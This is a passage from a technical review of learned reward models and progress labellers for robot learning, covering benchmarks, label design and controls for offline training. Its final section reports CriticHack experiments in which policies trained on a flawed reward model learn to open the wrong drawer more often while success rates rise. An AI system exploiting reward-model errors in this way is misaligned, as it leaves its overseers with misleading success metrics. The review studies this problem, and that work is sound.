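α is the rate at which progress was rising before the mistake, v is the progress when the mistake begins, and L is the length of the mistake in frames. After the mistake, the label rises fast enough to reach the stage's final value by its last frame. Suppose a stage runs from 25% to 50% over 100 frames and the robot makes a 20-frame mistake after frame 60. Progress reaches 40% before the mistake, falls by 0.25 percentage points per frame to 35%, and then rises by 0.75 points per frame to 50%.

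Wang and colleagues used these labels for a fairer test, comparing the order of a model's scores with the order of the labels instead of the order of the frames. In the cereal example, with actual progress as the reference, the accurate model would score 1 and the frame counter 0.37. The size of the fall is still only roughly estimated, because it depends on how long the mistake lasted. A quick drop that undoes the whole stage lowers the labels less than a slow fumble that undoes nothing.

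Their model, REMORA, carries a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. A cereal box in the gripper might mean 40% progress on the first try or 30% after a drop, and an average of the two would be wrong in both cases. REMORA picks the probability peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this reduced the average error to 3.3 percentage points, from 6.0 when taking the median. It made no useful difference on parcels, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

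Wang and colleagues also trained SARM, an earlier model, on the same labels. Its error on the bottle task was slightly larger, at 3.5 points, but it ordered the frames better, with a correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. The marked mistakes cover only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so both results mainly reflect ordinary progress. Every recording in ReSTEP also ends in success, so the dataset has no attempts where the robot never recovers.

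*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such failures. Its benchmark contains 1,101 recordings of 90 tasks, and 59.9% of the recordings show unsuccessful attempts. A VLM labelled the progress of every frame according to a fixed description of the task's stages, and people checked and corrected the labels. In the test, a model compares two frames from the same recording and judges whether the first shows more progress than the second, less, or about the same. Differences of up to 10 points count as the same. The last column of the table shows how often the model's final score fell in the correct third of the scale.

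| Model | Successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempts | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 81.5% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 78.7% | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 80.9% | 69.4% | 78.7% |

All four models did worse on unsuccessful attempts, and Robometer's performance fell the most. In one recording, the robot lifted a fork and dropped it outside the box. The larger Yuheng model lowered its progress estimate from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's was 71%.

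Yuheng receives pictures from one successful demonstration, each with a progress value, so it has a reference for what counts as half done. It estimates how closely the current frame corresponds to each picture, and its score is the average of the progress values, weighted by the estimated probabilities. GPT-6-Astra received the same pictures, but Robometer can't use them and worked from the instruction alone, so part of Robometer's disadvantage comes from having less information. The benchmark's labels also follow the same procedure as Yuheng's training labels. GPT-6-Astra's result is perhaps the most useful for an engineer today, since a general model with a few reference pictures did about as well as a specialised one.

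Liu and colleagues also trained their models with labels based on time. With these labels, the 27-billion-parameter model's average score across three kinds of agreement was 58.5% instead of 75.7%, and the smaller model's was 62.7% instead of 73.3%. The larger model did worse than the smaller one here, perhaps because it was better at learning to count. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models with time labels were also trained only on successful attempts and always compared a frame with pictures from its own video.

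For training, Liu and colleagues propose a potential-based reward with progress as the potential, plus a bonus for completing the task. The agent then gains nothing by dropping the box and picking it up again. With γ at 0.9, waiting at 60% progress gives a reward of −0.06 per step. The safeguard against dropping the box works only if the model's score falls when the drop happens. If the score stays at 71%, the agent receives almost no penalty for the drop.

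### Checking one step at a time

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into steps, tracks the current one, and uses a VLM only to judge whether that step is complete, not to estimate a percentage. When the VLM answers "yes", the system moves to the next step, gives a one-time bonus, and switches to the new step's reward.

To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues undid part of the task while a trained policy was running. When the record of progress could only move forward, the policy completed 1.5% of the attempts. When a VLM compared the scene with a reference picture and moved the record back, the policy completed 76.0%, almost the same as with a perfect record. Since it recovered without ever having practised recovery, the policy already had the necessary skills and only needed to be told to use them again.

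In live training on 75 simulated tasks, RoboStep's agents succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for agents trained on Robometer's rewards and 6.5% for those trained on the progress rewards of Wu and colleagues. The comparison is uneven because RoboStep's rewards within each step are programs that read positions and distances from the simulator, while the other two models had only images. The agents also learned from scratch, whereas Wu and colleagues designed their rewards to improve a policy that already worked fairly well.

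False positives did much more harm than missed completions. When Zhang and colleagues made the check wrongly accept 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. Wrongly rejecting 30% of completed steps only lowered it to 66.0%, since the agent could try again at the next check. Frequent checks increase the risk of accepting a step too early. With a false-positive rate of 5% per check, the chance of this happening at least once in eight independent checks is 34%. An offline labeller has an advantage because it can use later frames before accepting a step.

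## RoboReward: checking labels against human-verified scores

Progress models evaluate a task while it is under way. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) studies a simpler label, a single score from 1 to 5 for a finished attempt, and tests it against scores that people have checked. The team, which is different from the one behind CoREN, built a training set, trained two reward models on it and published a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, that others have since used to test newer models.

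### Making failures out of successes

A reward model has to recognise failures, but robot datasets contain few of them. The main source for RoboReward was Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. All the episodes that Lee and colleagues took from it were successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these could get every training label right by always answering 5, the score for success.

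RoboReward creates examples of failure from existing videos in two ways. The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video can serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot, or as a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. The second is to keep the instruction and cut the video at an early, middle or late point, so that it ends before the robot finishes the task.

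The scores follow a fixed rubric that considers only the final state. The examples here are invented.

| Score | Final state | Example from the cereal task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The robot has moved a mug |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The cereal is off the shelf but far from the fridge |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The cereal is on top of the fridge |
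| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet | The cereal is in the fridge, but the door is open |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The cereal is in the closed fridge |

GPT-5 mini described each video using one frame per second, then planned four new instructions that the video would satisfy to increasing degrees. A small text model wrote out the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejected any set whose scores didn't fit the rubric. GPT-5 mini also checked the shortened videos this way.

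The other source was RoboArena, a collection of policy tests on one type of robot arm, in which people scored each attempt. The combined data contained 45,072 training, 6,232 validation and 2,831 test examples, and no task description appeared in more than one set. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the training examples.

Both kinds of artificial failure are cleaner than most real ones because they are unlikely to include errors such as a slipping grip or a dropped box. A relabelled video shows a robot competently doing a different task, and a shortened one shows a robot that was about to succeed.

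### The human check and the error measure

For the test set, one person per episode watched the video and accepted or rejected the proposed score. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected episodes and drew the final 2,831 episodes from the rest. This is a weaker check than independent scoring, because the annotators saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it. Some may have accepted a 3 for an episode that they would have scored 4 themselves. A second annotator per episode would have shown how often people disagree, and therefore how low any labeller's error could be expected to be.

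The benchmark uses the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the predicted score and the verified one:

MAE = (1/N) · Σ |predicted score − verified score|

Suppose five episodes have verified scores of 5, 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the labeller gives 5, 3, 3, 5 and 2. The distances are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, so the MAE is 0.6. If the verified scores were spread evenly over the five levels, giving 3 every time would produce an MAE of 1.2.

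Labellers with the same MAE can do very different amounts of harm. A labeller that is off by one level on 60 of 100 episodes has an MAE of 0.6, the same as one that scores 15 complete failures as 5 and the other 85 episodes correctly. An agent trained on the second labeller's scores would learn that those 15 failures were ideal behaviour.

### The ranking in January 2026

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models. The overall error is the average over 23 subsets, one for each source dataset. The last two columns give each model's lowest and highest error on any subset.

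| Model | Rank | Overall MAE | RoboArena | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 | 1.933 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 | 2.070 |

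The size of RoboReward 8B's lead over GPT-5 mini depends on how the errors are averaged. The table weights each subset equally, so a subset of 19 episodes counts as much as RoboArena, which has 1,000. If every episode counted equally, the error would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, a wider gap than the table shows.

GPT-5 mini had approved the scores of the artificial failures, an apparent advantage, but that is probably not why it did better than the larger GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 by the widest margin on RoboArena, where the scores came from people.

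For an engineer with recordings from a single robot, the variation across robots matters more than a model's overall rank. On videos of two arms reaching for a towel or unfolding it, RoboReward 8B's error was 1.39, up from 1.09 before fine-tuning. On a dataset where a robot sets a table or makes coffee, fine-tuning raised the error from 0.70 to 1.20, while Gemini 3 Flash's error was 0.10. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model reduced the error on 19 subsets, increased it on three and left it unchanged on one. Scoring a sample of one's own recordings by hand is a better way to choose a labeller than relying on overall rank.

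### Results since then

The January ranking is out of date. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) reported in *FLORA* an MAE of 0.400 for Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on robot recordings, and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra. None of the other nine general models they tested beat RoboReward 8B. Kimi K3 came closest with an error of 0.682, compared with 0.780 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.882 for Claude Opus 5.

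Flora-Rewarder's advantage over GPT-6 Astra comes from partly completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on complete failures and complete successes. In one episode, the robot toppled a bottle but didn't knock it off the table. The verified score was 3, but GPT-6 Astra gave it a 1. Flora-Rewarder's advantage may come from familiarity with the rubric as much as from better perception, and it matters little if the scores are only needed to separate successes from failures.

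The prompt also makes a large difference. In *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a VLM first describes the video without being told the instruction, and a separate query then scores the description. With Gemini 3 Flash, this reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.70. However, part of the gain may have come from the scoring prompt for this benchmark, which also explained how to distinguish a 3 from a 4 in terms close to those Lee and colleagues used to make the labels.

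The same method had an error of 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra, worse than the 0.554 that Leng and colleagues got from that model with a single query. Memmel and colleagues also list 0.63 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If two groups' results for the same model can differ by 0.08, a difference of a few hundredths between models is weak evidence that one is better.

### What the artificial failures contribute

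Lee and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of the artificial failures.

| Training data | Overall MAE | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Trained without artificial failures, the model did worse overall than Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning (1.032). The natural failures in its training data came only from RoboArena's type of arm, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs failures from many robots and scenes.

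The rise from 0.845 to 1.450 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failures in the other 22 subsets are artificial too. A model trained on relabelled and shortened videos has an advantage on a test made the same way. RoboArena contains the benchmark's natural failures, and training on artificial failures made no real difference there. The model may already have learned what it needed for that robot from the RoboArena training data. A stronger test would use natural failures on a robot for which the model had seen only artificial ones.

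### Whether accuracy leads to better agents

Lee and colleagues tested the link between label accuracy and policy success in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained policies with DSRL, which starts with a diffusion policy already trained on demonstrations. DSRL leaves that policy unchanged and alters its actions by learning which noise to feed into it.

Lee and colleagues first compared agents trained on different kinds of reward. Agents trained on a VLM's progress scores, whether continuous or five-level, learned nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a VLM's success-or-failure labels did significantly worse. Lee and colleagues chose five levels for RoboReward because people can assign them more consistently than continuous scores.

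RoboReward then trained agents on three tasks, using rewards from the original VLM and from versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the agent's performance was 0.83. This result mostly compares less trained and more trained versions of the same labeller. The correlation could be lower across labellers that make different kinds of mistakes, as Müller and Kudenko's results suggest.

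The real-robot experiment used a WidowX arm and two tasks that the reward models had not seen in training. Each agent received one reward at the end of each attempt. Lee and colleagues tested each agent 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

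RoboReward 8B's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER is convincing on both tasks, at about three standard errors for the monkey and two and a half for the drawer. Its shortfall against human rewards is less certain. The standard errors account only for variation across the 20 test attempts, not between training runs.

The two models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. On the benchmark's subset recorded with WidowX arms, GPT-5 mini had an MAE of 0.53, compared with 0.77 for RoboReward 8B and 1.00 for Gemini Robotics-ER. If MAE is a good predictor of how well an agent learns, GPT-5 mini's rewards should produce the best agent of the three, but Lee and colleagues didn't train an agent with them.

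### What carries over to offline training

All of these agents learned by acting. The accuracy figures carry over well to offline training, where the labeller also scores existing recordings, as in the benchmark. The link between accuracy and success may be weaker offline, because better labels help little when nearly all the recorded behaviour is good, as in Venkataraman and colleagues' expert recordings.

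A single score at the end is also harder to use offline, where the agent can't try variations of a movement to find out which ones score highly. The scores are easier to use for choosing which recordings to imitate, as VLAW did with its success labels.

Memmel and colleagues provide some direct offline evidence, although they didn't include RoboReward. They recorded 50 good, 50 clumsy and 50 failed attempts by a two-armed robot to move a red book from a shelf to a box. A VLM scored progress at each moment, and the reward was the change in that score. They calculated each action's advantage by comparing the return that followed it with the average over the whole dataset. They then trained a policy to produce actions for a given advantage, and set the advantage to a positive value at test time.

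Imitating both the good and clumsy attempts without rewards gave a success rate of 20%. Rewards from the paper's own method raised this to 100%. Rewards from Robometer and TOPReward, which uses the probability a VLM gives to the word "True", also improved on imitation, but by less.

One could not have predicted this pattern from the errors on RoboRewardBench. Robometer's error of 0.75 is close to the 0.70 of Memmel and colleagues' method, yet its rewards were less useful. TOPReward's error is 1.80, but its rewards still helped. Offline training requires rewards that identify which parts of an attempt were good, and accuracy on the final score only roughly indicates whether they do.

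### Typical wrong scores

Lee and colleagues examined three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER on the WidowX tasks. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it a 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. In the third, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave it a 5.

When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe these videos, it identified the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. In one description, the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. The description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle, and in the description of the third video, the robot lowered the monkey onto the towel.

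Memmel and colleagues attribute errors like the first to confirmation bias, in which a model given the instruction reports that the robot followed it even when it didn't. They therefore leave the instruction out of the first query. But Lee and colleagues asked the model only to describe the video in detail, and it still reported a successful grasp that didn't happen. The video alone may suggest the task, since a gripper in front of a handle usually goes on to pull it.

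Lee and colleagues report that RoboReward 8B also makes mistakes of this kind. In a test by Memmel and colleagues, a robot had to press the enter key on a keyboard. The evidence of success, a small change on the screen, was not visible in the last frame. RoboReward scored a near miss as a success and a real press as a failure.

### What the benchmark leaves out

RoboRewardBench has one score per episode, so it can't test whether a labeller can find the step where an attempt went wrong. Leng and colleagues built such a test from 40 recordings of two-armed robots in which people had marked failures and clumsy actions. Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the failed steps. GPT-6 Astra, the second most accurate model on final scores, found none. In one case it described a part falling onto the table but labelled the step suboptimal rather than failed.

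Flora-Rewarder would still be hard to use for discarding bad steps, because it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures, and normal steps are far more common. In this test, that means roughly 430 false alarms alongside the 160 failures it found, so at most about a quarter of the steps it marked as failures were actual failures.

A final score also doesn't show progress that the robot made and then lost. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark whose labels remove credit when the robot undoes something it had achieved, for example when it shelves a book and then sweeps both the book and the shelf off the table. Annotators check the events behind each change in credit against the video.

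Like Robometer, RoboRewardBench relies on video alone, which may not show how firm a grip is. *Robo2Process* (2026) uses any available robot records, such as force and gripper readings, to label contact and motion, so these labels don't depend on what an annotator could see.

Most tasks in RoboRewardBench are short. Lee and colleagues leave longer, multi-stage tasks to future work and expect progress estimation and credit assignment to be harder in them. CoREN's six-step chores would count as long by this standard.

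The benchmark also has no videos of agents trained on the reward models it tests, only demonstrations and ordinary policy tests. Behaviour that exploits a reward model's errors may therefore be too rare in the videos to affect the MAE. RoboReward 8B later proved vulnerable to such exploitation.

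## Offline training with deliberately wrong rewards

Researchers often judge labels by training an agent on them and counting how often it succeeds. In offline training, this can be misleading because an agent may succeed even when its rewards are useless. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. On many datasets, the agents trained on wrong rewards did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes better.

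### Zero, random and negated rewards

Half of the 30 datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline RL. They record three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) that have to run forwards. Each robot has five datasets: random, medium and expert data come from random, medium-quality and expert policies, medium-expert data combine the medium and expert data, and medium-replay data come from many policies. The other 15 datasets record a robot arm on Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer. Each contains 10 recordings of a scripted controller and 100 of the same controller with random noise added to its actions.

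Li and colleagues trained five algorithms, including CQL, IQL and ATAC, on each of three wrong versions of the reward. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward, so that the agent received the most reward for what it should avoid. ATAC is explicitly pessimistic, meaning it judges a policy by low value estimates that still fit the recordings. The table gives some of the normalised scores, on which expert performance is about 100.

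| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 68.1 |
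| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 | 67.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | IQL | 96.8 | – | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 92.9 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC beat behaviour cloning by about 40 points with every wrong reward, and did better than with the true reward. The negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forwards, but the robot trained with it stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

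Wrong rewards lowered scores substantially where the recordings were more varied. On Hopper's medium-replay data, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 to between 48 and 77. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, it fell below the score for behavior cloning.

CQL's collapse on Walker2d, which looks like the worst failure, probably has little to do with the wrong rewards. For the wrong-reward experiments on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues had removed the steps in which the robot falls. When they removed the same steps but kept the true reward, CQL's score dropped just as far, from 81.4 to 2.1. They suspect that removing the falls made training unstable.

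Averaged over the 15 Meta-World tasks, ATAC succeeded in 73% of trials with the true reward, 72% with zero reward and 71% with the negated reward. For IQL, which several of the labelling systems use, the figures were 69%, 70% and 56%. Behaviour cloning reached 71%. In a test using IQL on these datasets, a labeller that scored every step zero would have looked as good as one that reproduced the true reward.

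The results make the wrong rewards look somewhat better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and kept whichever gave the best true performance. An engineer without the true reward can't choose settings this way.

### Why staying near the recordings can be enough

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

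maximise the return under the given reward, subject to E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] = 0

Here c is 1 if the recordings never show that action in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore tries to stay within recorded behaviour for the whole attempt, not just at the next step. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. Their proof covers nine algorithms, including ATAC but not CQL or IQL.

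The reward can only choose among behaviours that satisfy the constraint. If all of those are good, almost any reward will do.

Suppose that a robot has to carry a glass across a kitchen in ten steps, and the recordings contain two ways of doing it. In half of them the robot moves slowly and arrives. In the other half it moves fast, and an operator stops it after three steps, before it drops the glass. The labels are wrong, and give 0.5 for each fast step and 0 for each slow one. Nobody recorded what follows the third fast step, so a pessimistic algorithm assumes something bad, say −1 for each of the seven missing steps. Without discounting, the totals are

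slow: 10 · 0 = 0

fast: 3 · 0.5 − 7 · 1 = −5.5

The agent carries the glass slowly, although the labels favour speed. A cloned policy would start fast in half of its attempts.

Now suppose the operator lets the fast attempts run on after the robot drops the glass at the fourth step, and the robot continues empty-handed to the tenth. These more complete recordings make the agent worse, because all ten fast steps now earn 5 in total and the agent learns to drop the glass.

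The algorithm's pessimism also has to outweigh the errors in the labels. If slow steps earned −1 and fast ones 1, the slow attempt would total −10 and the interrupted fast attempt −4. The algorithm would prefer the slow attempt only if it assumed a loss of more than about 1.9 for each missing step.

Li and colleagues say data has a length bias when better attempts last longer. Hopper and Walker2d recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to be better. Li and colleagues removed the falls themselves because a recorded fall would count as familiar. Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward matters much more there. In the Meta-World data, Li and colleagues marked success as a state in which the agent can stay forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. The original Meta-World has no such marker, so successes and failures are equally long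 and the advantage generally disappears. Real robot data may well have a length bias, because operators stop attempts that look dangerous.

A policy trained on wrong rewards can also behave well because most of its data shows good behaviour. Suppose 90 of 100 equally long recordings show the slow carry, the other ten show a fast one, and wrong labels give the fast actions an advantage 0.5 higher than the slow ones. With IQL's imitation weights at β = 3, each fast recording counts 4.5 times as much as a slow one. The ten fast recordings then count as much as 45 slow ones, and the policy still moves slowly two times in three. At β = 0.3, the only other value Li and colleagues tried, it moves slowly 89% of the time. Expert data contains hardly any bad behaviour to imitate, which explains the HalfCheetah expert scores.

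The survival instinct can make policies safer. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots and trained ATAC, which has no safety constraint, on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets, compared with seven for the best specialised algorithm for each dataset, though ATAC usually earned less reward. A labeller that recognises the moment before a failure might therefore help just by cutting the recording there. Li and colleagues also warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right policy if the recordings are biased towards bad behaviour.

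### Datasets that do depend on the reward

Shin and colleagues had already tested 17 D4RL datasets with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the method behind IQL's final imitation step. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, and also measured a policy that acts at random. Some of the returns are below.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
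|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze, medium-sized | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |

To decide where the reward matters, Shin and colleagues calculated

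loss = (true − best of the other three) / (true − worst of the other three)

and counted anything negative as zero. The loss was 87% and 86% in the two mazes and 58% in the traffic task. On ten of the 17 datasets it was below 5%. HalfCheetah's random data sit exactly at the chosen threshold of 20%. Shin and colleagues also kept a kitchen dataset with a listed loss of 25%, but its printed scores don't support this, since the true reward and zero reward both scored 0.3.

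The reward matters in the maze tasks because the recordings show a ball travelling to many random places, and only the reward identifies the right one. A household robot's recordings would be similar if they mixed many chores. An agent that stays close to such data could end up doing any of those chores.

The effect of wrong rewards on a given dataset can depend on the training algorithm. On Hopper's medium-replay data, AWR did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one, while ATAC lost between a quarter and a half of its score with wrong rewards. AWR may have made less use of the true reward. A labelling study therefore has to run its controls with the same algorithm it uses to train on the labels.

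*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced new datasets in response to the survival-instinct result. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Meta-World datasets from that paper because agents can't learn these tasks from random or constant rewards. Such data make differences between reward models easy to see. On a hammering task, IQL succeeded in 65% of trials with the true reward, 6% with a reward model fitted to 500 separate comparisons, and 50% with Choi and colleagues' method, which used the same number of comparisons. Their method ranks stretches of behaviour in lists, from which it can derive many further comparisons.

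### Controls for a labelling study

These results suggest comparing an agent trained on the labels with several others, trained on the same recordings.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did equally well | Systems that include it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Errors in the labels did no visible harm | Offline RL-VLM-F in simulation; PLARE, with true preferences |
| Constant or zero reward | The labels may have contributed nothing | Offline RL-VLM-F in simulation |
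| Shuffled labels | It didn't matter which behaviour got the high rewards | Offline RL-VLM-F, by flipping half of a perfect labeller's answers |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation was enough | Offline RL-VLM-F in simulation; PLARE |

A nonzero constant reward can affect training when recordings differ in length, so zero is the safer choice. Shin and colleagues show that AWR with zero reward is identical to behaviour cloning, because every action then has an advantage of zero. The same holds for IQL. But if the reward is 1 at every step, a ten-step recording has a higher return than a three-step one, and AWR imitates the longer recording more. If the reward is −1 at every step, AWR imitates the shorter one more. In a task where recordings end at success, a constant of −1 therefore favours finishing quickly, which is close to a true reward.

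Shuffling keeps the same reward values but assigns them to the wrong steps or pairs, so the learned reward still varies, unlike a constant reward. In Venkataraman and colleagues' drawer task with random recordings, the VLM's labels beat a constant reward by 72 points but beat random labels by only 40.

All of these controls need recordings of varying quality, not just expert ones. Offline RL-VLM-F uses recordings of three quality levels in simulation, but its dressing experiment compared the method only with an imitation policy. CoREN's experiments include neither a constant reward nor behaviour cloning. Like the offline test in *Robometer*, they include an agent rewarded only for success, which is a weak control because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from.

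Some newer work uses stricter comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports IQL's scores with the true reward and with zero reward for every offline task. On most tasks, these serve as upper and lower limits for the scores with learned rewards. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) flips 10%, 20% or 40% of people's preference labels and measures the correlation between the learned and the true reward at each step. The survival instinct can't inflate that correlation, because measuring it doesn't involve a policy.

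In *Dream2Reward* (2026), reward models label recordings of a real robot arm, and a value function trained on those labels adjusts the actions of an existing policy. The baseline, which is the same policy without the adjustment, is close to a zero-reward control because a value function trained on zero rewards should be flat and leave the actions unchanged.

*Grana* (2026) gives some evidence that better labels lead to better offline policies. Several reward models scored the same recordings of two real tasks, and agents were then trained with the same algorithm. The recordings showed 50 attempts at inserting a star-shaped piece and 45 at moving a tube from a box to a rack. Agents trained on Grana's rewards succeeded in 65.0% and 66.7% of trials, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best competitor on each task. Four of the reward sources were also tested for accuracy on 50 other tasks,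 and agents trained on the more accurate rewards succeeded at an equal or higher rate on both real tasks.

Chance alone would put four sources in the right order on one task about once in 24 times, or more often with ties. The success rates alone would be weaker evidence, because the last stage of training used BPPO, an algorithm that starts from a cloned policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that, in a driving simulation, zero labels disturbed BPPO's training less than IQL's or CQL's.

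## CriticHack: when an accurate reward model teaches the wrong behaviour

The *Grana* comparison suggests that more accurate rewards produce better policies, but a reward model can be accurate on average across many kinds of behaviour and still give high scores to one particular mistake. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on rewards with this fault. The robot then succeeded more often but also made the mistake more often.

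### The middle drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer doesn't open that far and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The drawer positions in the simulator determine these outcomes, not the reward model.

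The robot started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations and learned live for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and output a probability that the robot had completed the task, and this probability was the reward. Control runs used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, but their reward measured how far the middle drawer had really opened.

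Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe for live training | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs trained on Robometer's scores raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-drawer openings. The 1.6-point change with true completion as the reward is within the margin of error, so the extra wrong-drawer openings come from the reward, not the training method. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it climb from 17% to 27% and concluded that the reward was working.

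*Robometer* had already reported this fault in a rival model, the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward, which often gave top scores in a live experiment when a real robot arm picked up the wrong object. The policy trained on RoboReward's scores succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the one trained on Robometer's. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer. Its published recipe ends an attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

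The trained policies behaved the same way on a real Franka arm, without further training. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of 120 trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that training on Robometer led to more of these failures, but uncertain how many more. The success rates were 10.8% with the starting policy, 17.5% after training on Robometer and 20.0% after training on true completion.

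### An AUROC of 0.85

A common test of a reward model is how well its scores separate successes from failures, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every success outscores every failure, and 0.5 is chance level.

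On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. But in 352 of the 424 failures, the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and such failures are easy to recognise. Against these alone, the AUROC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

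(352/424) · 0.914 + (72/424) · 0.539 = 0.850

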